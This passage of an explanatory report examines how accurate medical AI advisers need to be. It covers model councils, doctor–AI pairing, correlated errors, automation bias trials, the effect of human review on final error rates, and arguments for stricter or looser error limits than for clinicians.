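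The councils were better at removing dangerous recommendations than at adding missing ones. Misaghi and colleagues report that omissions alone accounted for 60% of the councils' harmful answers and 45% of the individual models'. Because the councils gave fewer harmful answers overall, answers that were harmful through omissions alone still fell, from about 14% of all answers to 10%. Answers with a harmful recommendation fell much further, from 17% to 6%. That reduction is useful, but most of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, so a council may help least with the most common kind of severe error.

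The rates depend heavily on the grader. A second AI grader found harm in 33% of the leading models' individual answers, compared with the first grader's 22.5%, although it also preferred the councils. AI graders can also share errors with the models they grade. Kim and colleagues found that when a model marks others by its own answers, it overrates less accurate models because it accepts the mistakes they share. Giving the grader the specialists' answers, as was done for the eye cases, should reduce this problem.

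### Combining doctors and AI

A doctor and an AI could make a better pair than two AIs because they learn in different ways. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 cases from the online platform that Barnett and colleagues used. They had 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

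The doctors and the models answered separately, and a program then combined their answers like votes. A first choice counted as one vote, a second choice as half a vote and a third choice as a third of a vote. The program also gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. It matched each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary so that different names for the same disease were counted together.

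The AI models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models had listed it in 31% to 51% of those. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's errors and a model's, which is no higher than the correlation in the hypothetical mix of easy and hard cases above.

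Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician improved every model's results. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Why a less accurate adviser can be the better checker follows from a version of the formula that allows two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Both advisers are wrong with probability

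*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong 5% of the time. If the hospital adds a second AI with the same error rate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, both would be wrong in 2.6% of cases. If it instead adds a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the AI's, both would be wrong in 1.8% of cases. At a correlation of 0.3, that figure would rise to 2.5%, almost as high as with the second AI. The doctor would also disagree with the AI more than twice as often as the second AI would, and someone would have to settle those disagreements correctly.

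Pooling more doctors' diagnoses helped further. Groups of five physicians missed the diagnosis in 22% of cases, and they had listed it in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. The models could help these groups less, catching only 17% to 32% of the diagnoses the groups missed. Few hospitals could ask five doctors about every patient, but Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another doctor only when the first doctor and the AI disagree, or when the doctor is unsure. That would save time, though it would miss the cases in which the doctor and the AI confidently make the same mistake.

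The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which probably explains why physicians missed nearly half the diagnoses. The researchers therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what ordinary clinics could expect. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer errors for a doctor to catch, but doctors still seem to add something. In NOHARM's study of 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues calculated that plans combining each physician's advice with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have outscored either the physicians or the AI alone.

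The physicians on the platform made their diagnoses without seeing the AI's. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may simply adopt it, which would make their errors more correlated. The measured benefit of combining votes therefore applies only if the hospital collects the two opinions separately.

### Reducing shared errors

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how a developer with only one set of training data can keep several models from all failing on the same person. They prove mathematical results about simple yes-or-no classifiers but didn't test those results on chatbots. They distinguish errors caused by chance during training from errors caused by gaps in the data.

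Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. If an unlucky choice causes an error about a particular patient, training again on the same data may correct it. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of producing a model that is wrong about this patient, and the runs are independent given the data. The chance that five models are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar rapid decline for learning methods whose results depend mainly on these random choices and hardly at all on which data the developer happened to collect.

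Retraining can't help if the data contain nobody like the patient. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of these patients, and every model trained on a sample without them may make the same mistake about them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2,300. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

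They also point out that a developer can divide the data and train each model on a separate part. Under idealized conditions, there is a better guarantee on the chance that two models are both wrong than on the error rate of one model trained on all the data. But each model learns from less data, so it may be less accurate by itself, which is a drawback if most patients will consult only one.

A hospital that buys its models can't usually choose their training data, but it can measure their shared errors. It could give two models the same 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses and count how many both get wrong. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, the hospital should find two or three shared errors if the errors are independent and about 26 if their correlation is 0.5. That difference is large enough to detect without a huge trial. To learn whether a second AI is a better checker than a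 second doctor, the hospital would also have to give the doctor the same cases.

A second opinion can also help by drawing on different information. If a man with chest pain doesn't mention that he is sweating, a second chatbot that reads the same message will lack that fact too, even if a different company built it and trained it on different data. A nurse who asks about sweating, or a heart tracing, could reveal what both chatbots missed.

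## What happens when a person checks the AI

A hospital could accept a fairly high error rate from an AI if its staff caught most of the errors. Wu and colleagues note that AI developers count on physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

A reviewer can accept bad advice or reject good advice. If the assistant tells the man with chest pain that he strained a muscle and a nurse agrees after reading the reply, she may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. If the assistant tells him to call an ambulance, she may send him to bed instead. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the reason is distrust of machines, but a busy reviewer may also just overlook the advice.

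### Older research

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues compared people who did simulated flight tasks with and without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed some of its wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites their explanation that people make less effort to look for other information when a machine offers an answer.

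The same article describes similar results in medicine. Machines that record heart tracings often print a suggested diagnosis. In one study of tracings that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. In another study, wrong alerts from prescribing software led doctors to make more prescribing errors overall.

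Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate on a standard scale how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
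|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. If the 12 mammograms with wrong AI ratings were harder to read, the radiologists would have made some of these errors without the AI.

### The final error rate

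What matters to patients is the error rate after the review. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *a* the chance that the reviewer ends up wrong when the AI is wrong, and *b* the chance that the reviewer ends up wrong when the AI is right. Then

final error rate = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*.

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice for 50 of 1,000 patients, an error rate of 5%. The doctor who reviews the advice corrects 20 of those errors, but also turns right advice into a wrong decision for 38 of the other 950 patients. That leaves 68 wrong decisions, so the final error rate is 6.8%, which is higher than the AI's own rate.

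The next table varies the 60% and keeps the other two figures the same.

| Reviewer wrong when the AI is wrong | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 8.8% |

The doctor's review lowers the error rate only if it corrects more than 76% of the AI's errors.

Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, describes a recent paper in JAMA Internal Medicine which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. In the example they do add up, since 3 percentage points of the final error rate come from AI errors that the doctor accepted and 3.8 from errors that the doctor introduced. But if the doctor changed only 1% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, the final rate would be just under 4%, which is lower than the AI's rate alone.

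Review helps more when the AI makes more errors. With the original 60% and 4%, a doctor would reduce a 20% error rate to 15.2% but raise a 1% error rate to about 4.6%. Review lowers the error rate only when the AI's own error rate is above about 9%. The doctor's behaviour would probably also change with the AI's accuracy. People tend to trust a more accurate AI more, so they would reject good advice less often and catch a smaller share of the AI's errors.

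The doctor can still do better with the AI than without it. If the same doctor working alone would be wrong in 10% of cases, using the AI reduces that to 6.8%. The pair then makes fewer errors than the doctor alone but more than the AI alone, and trials often find this pattern.

### A trial with planted errors

The most direct test of automation bias with a chatbot took place in Pakistan from June to August 2025. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and any conventional resources.

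The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
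|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The uncertainty range for the 14-point difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 44 people.

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of the second group's six cases contained no planted errors. If that group matched the other group on those three cases, its first-choice diagnosis must have been wrong in about 38% of the cases with errors. The figure was probably higher for physicians who read the faulty advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

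The group with unaltered advice also got the diagnosis wrong 9.5% of the time. If we assume that the unaltered advice was correct and put the trial's figures into the formula, physicians advised by an AI with a 5% error rate would be wrong in about 10.9% of similar cases. Accepted AI errors would account for only 1.9 percentage points of that, and the other 9 would come from cases in which the AI was right. With a good AI, these physicians would therefore make more errors by failing to use correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, although the trial is well known as evidence of automation bias.

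The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The advice had errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Physicians might have become suspicious after noticing an error, or they might be even less watchful with an AI that is nearly always right.

A 2026 follow-up study with 72 physicians tested two possible remedies, reminders about the AI's accuracy and signals of how confident doctors should be in each recommendation. A doctor who is reminded that an AI is right nine times in ten still doesn't know which answers are wrong. A confidence signal could help identify them, but only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and language models tend to report high confidence in nearly all their diagnoses.

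Explanations have also been disappointing. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the AI also displayed explanations, which was not a statistically significant improvement (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

### Whether a colleague's error would do the same

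Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. If a respected colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses, the physicians might have done just as badly.

The trial can't rule this out, because both groups knew that the recommendations came from ChatGPT. To settle the question, researchers would need a third group that received the same faulty recommendations but believed a human colleague had written them. If that group did better than the group that knew the faulty advice came from ChatGPT, the machine's authority would be part of the problem. Comparing both with a fourth group that received no recommendations would show how much harm the faulty advice did from each source.

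Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did something similar with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it inaccurate, but the researchers told physicians that some of it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Radiologists also rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though physicians may trust AI more now than they did in 2021.

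The reason doctors accept wrong advice affects whether professional norms carry over to AI, though a hospital can calculate its final error rate without knowing it. If doctors are as easily misled by a colleague as by an AI, medicine already tolerates this weakness whenever one doctor advises another. But a doctor may ask a colleague about a few patients a week, while an AI can comment on every patient. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about this kind of research, adds that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, whereas developers can design an AI to communicate its uncertainty.

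Most of this evidence comes from written cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. The trial compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors physicians would have caught.

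### Whether doctors learn that an AI is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, that tested whether doctors stop trusting a faulty AI once they see what happens to their patients.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

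Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
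| Drug useless: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels and acted on them, which made the labels look correct. In the first experiment, treating 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the rest would lead to about 19 recoveries among the 30 in the first group and 14 in the second. A physician who remembered only which patients recovered would conclude that the AI had been right. To notice the mistake, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but a typical physician left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

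In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they used the drug. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training doesn't seem to protect against it.

The task was artificial, and physicians had no other information about the patients. They may also have assumed that someone had validated the AI, which would be reasonable in a hospital. The experiments didn't include labels from a human expert, so they can't show that physicians find an AI's labels harder to doubt than a person's. But the physicians learned every outcome immediately, whereas an emergency doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who went home. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on its staff to notice from experience that an AI is wrong.

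### Good advice that doctors don't use

In other trials, the main problem is that doctors don't use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half could use a language model as well as conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

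Wu and colleagues studied this with a newer model and harder questions. In the NOHARM study, 101 generalist physicians wrote 606 plans. Each physician wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But some who could use it didn't, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Longer conversations didn't lead to better scores. The physicians left many appropriate recommendations in the transcripts out of their plans, which helps explain why they still scored below many AI systems.

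The gap in scores between physicians who used the AI and those who didn't was wider than the gap between the randomly assigned groups. Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the physicians who chose to use the AI may have been more skilled or had easier cases. Physicians were also scored as strictly as AI, so some of the omissions counted against them may have been steps they thought too obvious to write down.

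These results are typical. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate, and that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

The same doctor can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting a wrong answer that sounds plausible and dismissing a right one that sounds odd. A hospital needs its doctors to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A general instruction to trust it more, or to trust it less, won't achieve that. Doctors who trusted the AI more would accept more of its good advice but also more of its errors.

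### Who should answer first

The order of work may affect how well doctors use an AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but gave a GPT-4 system instructions for working with a clinician. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

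Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with conventional resources and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI clearly helped clinicians whether they saw it before or after making their own assessment. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% could be due to the clinicians having a second chance to think, but the group that saw the AI first had no such chance and scored even higher. The two groups' overall scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

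The AI also made some answers worse. When clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8%) and rose in 52.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. It concludes that doctors need to think for themselves before they can catch the AI's errors.

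The two findings are compatible. The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues was better than the clinicians, so deferring to it raised their scores. Suppose doctors who see the AI's answer first are wrong in 80% of the cases it gets wrong and 2% of the cases it gets right, while doctors who see it later are wrong in 60% and 4% of those cases. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, showing its answer first lowers the final error rate from 6.8% to 5.9%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, showing its answer first raises the final error rate from 15.2% to 17.6%. A hospital would therefore have to know how good its AI is before deciding when doctors should see its answer.

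A clinician who answers before seeing the AI's analysis may still not get an independent second opinion, because the clinician's answer can influence the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases in which the AI went first and 29 in which the clinician did. When the AI went first, its analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When the clinician went first and the AI could see the answers, that rose to 48%, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion has to withhold the clinician's answer until the AI has given its own.

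### How accurate the AI has to be

Instead of measuring the final error rate, a hospital could start from the rate it wants and work back to the accuracy it needs from the AI. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, does this with a simulation. The main version assumes that nurses make an error only when they follow wrong advice:

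error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy).

Reliance is the share of the AI's recommendations that nurses follow. It rises with task complexity, falls with experience and rises slightly as the AI becomes more accurate. The table gives the accuracy an AI would need to meet each of three target error rates.

| Nurse and task | Errors below 5% | Below 10% | Below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
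| Ten years' experience, complex task | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| No experience, simple task | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The first row is close to what one would expect without a simulation. If inexperienced nurses follow about 94% of the advice on complex tasks, their error rate will be almost the same as the AI's.

The main version also assumes that a nurse who overrules the AI is always right. Tajima drops this assumption in a second version, a special case of the formula above, in which a nurse who doesn't follow the AI is as likely to be right as when working alone. If experienced nurses are right 80% of the time alone and ignore about 43% of the advice on simple tasks, their error rate can't fall below 8.6%, even with a perfect AI. If they are right 70% of the time or less, no AI can bring their error rate below 10%.

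In the simulation, the required accuracy also depends heavily on how often people catch errors. For inexperienced nurses on complex tasks with a target of 20%, it falls from 77.9% to 51.6% if they follow wrong advice only half as often as the main version assumes.

A hospital shouldn't use these numbers as a standard. The figures for how reliance changes with accuracy come from three experiments with 3,502 people, none of them recruited as nurses, who used a computer's predictions to guess whether participants in speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds. The target error rates are just a range of possibilities, and the method can't determine which rate is acceptable because it takes that rate as its starting point.

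### Whether review justifies a looser limit

The formula for the final error rate can be rearranged to show how much allowance a hospital could make for human review. If the final rate must not exceed *T*, the AI's error rate can be at most

(*T* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*),

as long as *b* is below *T* and *a* is above it. The table gives the result for a final limit of 5%.

| Reviewer wrong when the AI is wrong | AI limit if the reviewer spoils 1% of right answers | AI limit if the reviewer spoils 4% |
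|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 1.3% |

The hospital could accept an AI that is wrong in a fifth of cases if an excellent reviewer checked its advice. If the reviewer missed 60% of the AI's errors and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, the hospital would need an AI that is wrong in fewer than 2% of cases, which is stricter than the 5% it could allow with no reviewer.

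The experiments suggest that excellent reviewers are rare. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of heart tracings, the physicians in Pakistan were wrong in roughly 38% of the cases with planted errors, and the radiologists were wrong in 55% to 80% of the cases where the AI misled them. These figures come from very different tasks, and a hospital's own staff could do better or worse. But clinicians in the Qazi and Everett trials had ten minutes or more for each case, much longer than a busy doctor would spend checking a routine reply.

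Reviewers may also get worse over time. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies became less proficient. A doctor who is losing diagnostic skill will find it harder to spot a wrong diagnosis.

Professional rules already assign responsibility to the reviewer. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, stated in 2024 that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, questions whether physicians can still do the checking this assumes. Holding physicians responsible gives an injured patient someone to hold to account and may make doctors more careful. It may also make them reluctant to overrule a system with a better record than theirs, since doing so can be legally risky.

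Review by a professional therefore doesn't by itself justify allowing an AI more errors. It can do so if the hospital has measured, with its own staff working at their normal pace, how many of the AI's errors they correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. The developer of a public chatbot can't claim this allowance, because the only person checking the advice is the patient.

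## Whether AI should meet a stricter or a looser limit than people

After measuring its doctors and its AI in the same way, a hospital still has to decide whether the AI's limit should be the doctors' error rate. Liu, the physician who runs a digital health company, wants AI to be at least as safe as the average clinician. Most survey respondents want it to be safer than that. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues that using a less accurate AI can sometimes be permissible, or even obligatory.

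Earlier philosophical work on double standards mostly concerned transparency, meaning how far an adviser can show how it reached a decision. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) favour the same standard of transparency for people and machines, while Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) favour a higher one for machines. Mainz and colleagues argue only about accuracy, which they define as the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. Their position is compatible with wanting an AI to explain itself better than a doctor does.

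### Equal limits

A missed heart attack destroys the same amount of muscle whether a doctor or an AI misses it. Suppose a hospital tolerates a miss rate of 2% from its doctors but only 1% from an AI, and the AI achieves 1.5%. The hospital would reject the AI and keep relying on doctors who miss 50 more cases for every 10,000 people sent home. A looser limit for the AI would cause the same number of extra misses if it let an AI with a 2.5% miss rate replace those doctors.

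This argument works when the AI and the doctors would advise the same patients and their advice would go through the same checks afterwards. The hospital also has to choose which doctors to compare the AI with. Mainz and colleagues suggest using the best person who is reasonably available. A brilliant specialist can't see every patient, and a poor clinician sets too low a standard.

Whether an AI is acceptable can depend on whether its limit is stricter or looser than the one for people. In one study covered by *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, an AI caught 70 of 76 cases and the local radiologists caught 25, although the AI also raised 198 false alarms and the radiologists raised 25. In another, an AI caught 53 of 56 cases and a radiologist caught all 56. The two AIs had similar sensitivity, 92% and 95%, but only the first caught more cases than the people it might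 replace.

A hospital could also apply an equal limit to a whole service. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers an AI that dismisses some mammograms as clear, so that radiologists read only the rest. The AI will miss a few cancers, but radiologists might catch more of the cancers in the mammograms they still read. If they caught 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in those mammograms, the AI could take over about 36% of all the mammograms without increasing the total number of missed cancers. If they caught 70%, it could take over about 53%. The hospital would have to check that its radiologists improve this much. Even then, the AI would miss some women's cancers that a radiologist would have caught.

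### Reasons for a stricter limit

Professional norms allow for human limitations. Doctors get tired, and a profession that never let beginners treat patients would run out of experienced doctors. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) points out that approved AI devices in the United States are usually "locked", so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day one and day 100. A trainee's mistakes at least help to produce a better doctor, whereas a locked device's mistakes have no such benefit unless the developer uses them to improve the next version.

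Whether AI should meet a stricter limit than doctors depends on the burden of preventing its errors. If developers can prevent an error with less burden than doctors can, Learned Hand's formula for negligence implies a lower tolerable error rate for the AI. It implies a higher one if the burden is greater for developers, for example where a doctor could prevent the error by examining the patient and a chatbot can't.

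The number of users matters for the same reason. Suppose it costs $1 million to correct a fault that causes one missed heart attack for every 100,000 people with chest pain, and each missed heart attack does $100,000 of harm. A clinic that built its own software for 1,000 such patients a year would prevent $1,000 of harm a year by correcting the fault, so it could reasonably leave it alone. A developer whose assistant advises ten million such patients a year would prevent $10 million of harm a year and should correct it. Each patient faces the same risk in both cases, but the developer can spread the cost over far more people. Large numbers of users also make shared faults more dangerous, though less so if the developer can find and correct them within days.

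Another argument is that a doctor who makes terrible mistakes can lose their license, whereas an AI has none to lose. Legislators can fill this gap in regulation. Britain, for example, has permits for driverless passenger services under regulations that took effect on 15 May 2026. According to an expert comment from the University of Warwick, operators are reassessed periodically, and the authorities can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit on safety grounds. The argument is stronger against a general chatbot that gives medical advice without such a permit, particularly if its developer rarely learns what happened to users.

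A stricter limit can also lead to more deaths while people wait for a better product. Suppose doctors in one region miss 100 cancers a year, an AI available now would miss 90, and a better one, due in two years, would miss 50. Refusing the first AI would mean 20 more missed cancers over those two years. But if selling it removed the developer's reason to hurry and delayed the better AI by more than six months, refusing it would result in fewer missed cancers overall.

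### Reasons for a looser limit

Mainz and colleagues give low cost and speed as reasons for accepting a less accurate AI. They deliberately consider the cases that are hardest to defend, in which an AI alone makes decisions about deadly diseases.

Their example of speed is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. They cite a system called Sepsis Watch that predicts it a median of five hours before it would normally become apparent, and research suggesting that each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. In their invented comparison, doctors are right about 90 of 100 patients and an AI is right about 80. The doctors miss five patients with sepsis, who die, and diagnose another ten too late to save them. The AI misses ten, who die, but diagnoses the others in time. Ten patients die instead of 15, although the AI makes twice as many errors. (They describe all 100 patients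 as having sepsis, but the numbers work only if some of them don't.)

The example assumes that everyone the AI diagnoses survives, but the AI would still do better if up to four of those patients died. The example also requires treatment to be fairly safe for people who don't need it. Mainz and colleagues say this is true of antibiotics and fluids for individual patients, which is a little optimistic, since antibiotics can cause severe allergic reactions.

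However, a hospital could accept this AI without giving it a looser limit on deaths. If the hospital counted deaths instead of wrong predictions, the AI would meet a limit that the doctors failed to meet. The speed argument is a good reason to count late diagnoses as errors, which the usual measures of accuracy don't do.

The argument from cost supports a looser limit. If an AI is slightly less accurate but much cheaper, a hospital can spend the savings on other patients and may prevent more harm overall. Mainz and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair. If a cheaper test missed more stomach cancers and the savings paid for better treatment of broken ankles, many people would object, no matter how many ankles healed well. The argument is more persuasive when the hospital accepts slightly worse diagnosis of a minor condition to improve care for a serious one.

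Lenskjold and colleagues describe something close to this. Their hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis so that radiologists would have more time for complicated scans. The argument succeeds if the radiologists spend the time that way, but fails if the hospital employs fewer of them and doesn't spend the money it saves on patients.

For many users, the alternative to AI advice is no professional advice, or none for months. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) notes that a shortage of clinicians has left patients on long waiting lists. On NOHARM's specialist consultations, even the worst AI system was safer than doing nothing. A regulator that bans an imperfect AI adviser is therefore partly responsible for what happens to the people who would have used it.

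Suppose that 50 people are having heart attacks at home. If they had to guess what to do, 25 would go to hospital. A nurse on the phone would send 42 of them, and an AI would send 40. If all 50 would otherwise have guessed, using the AI means 15 more people go to hospital. If all 50 would otherwise have called the nurse, two fewer go. The AI increases the number who go as long as fewer than about 88% of its users would otherwise have called the nurse and the rest would have guessed.

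This example's weak point is its assumption that people do better with the AI than by guessing. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one. The models were old, but a developer that wants a looser limit because its users have no other source of advice should have to show that its product improves their decisions. The developer should also tell users who can reach a nurse to call one, since they are the ones the looser limit would harm.

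### What people say they would accept

The Copenhagen AI misclassified the first patient it assessed, and the team was surprised by how sceptical they became. At a morning conference in February 2022, they asked the department's staff, including secretaries, how often human readers may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often an AI may. Among the 44 people whose answers they analysed, the average was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The team excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would have raised the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4%.

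Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays and that this AI had an error rate of 13%. The staff's limit for humans was therefore close to what humans achieve. Their limit for AI would rule out software that makes about as many errors as the people it would replace.

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) conducted a more careful survey in Sweden in 2025, reported in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. They posted questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults from the general population, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three tasks (assessing chest pain, assessing sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on heart tracings) and how well humans perform them. For each task, respondents gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

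For chest pain, the comparison was with a nurse.

| | Nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 100 people who need referral | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred, out of 100 people who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The pattern was similar for the other two tasks, with both groups wanting the AI to outperform people.

These limits imply a very low miss rate. If 50 of every 1,000 callers need referral, about 2.4% of the people the nurse reassures should have been referred. At the physicians' limit, the figure would be 0.5%, half the lower end of ACEP's range for patients who have had hospital tests.

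Existing systems may struggle to meet such limits. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested an AI that reads heart tracings on 5,031 patients. At a setting that caught 97.6% of heart attacks, the AI ruled out a heart attack in only 706 patients, 23 of whom were having one. It cleared only about 17% of the patients without a heart attack, whereas the Swedish respondents wanted an AI to clear half of the people with chest pain who didn't need referral. The tasks differ, though, and adding a troponin test allowed doctors to rule out a heart attack in a third of all patients.

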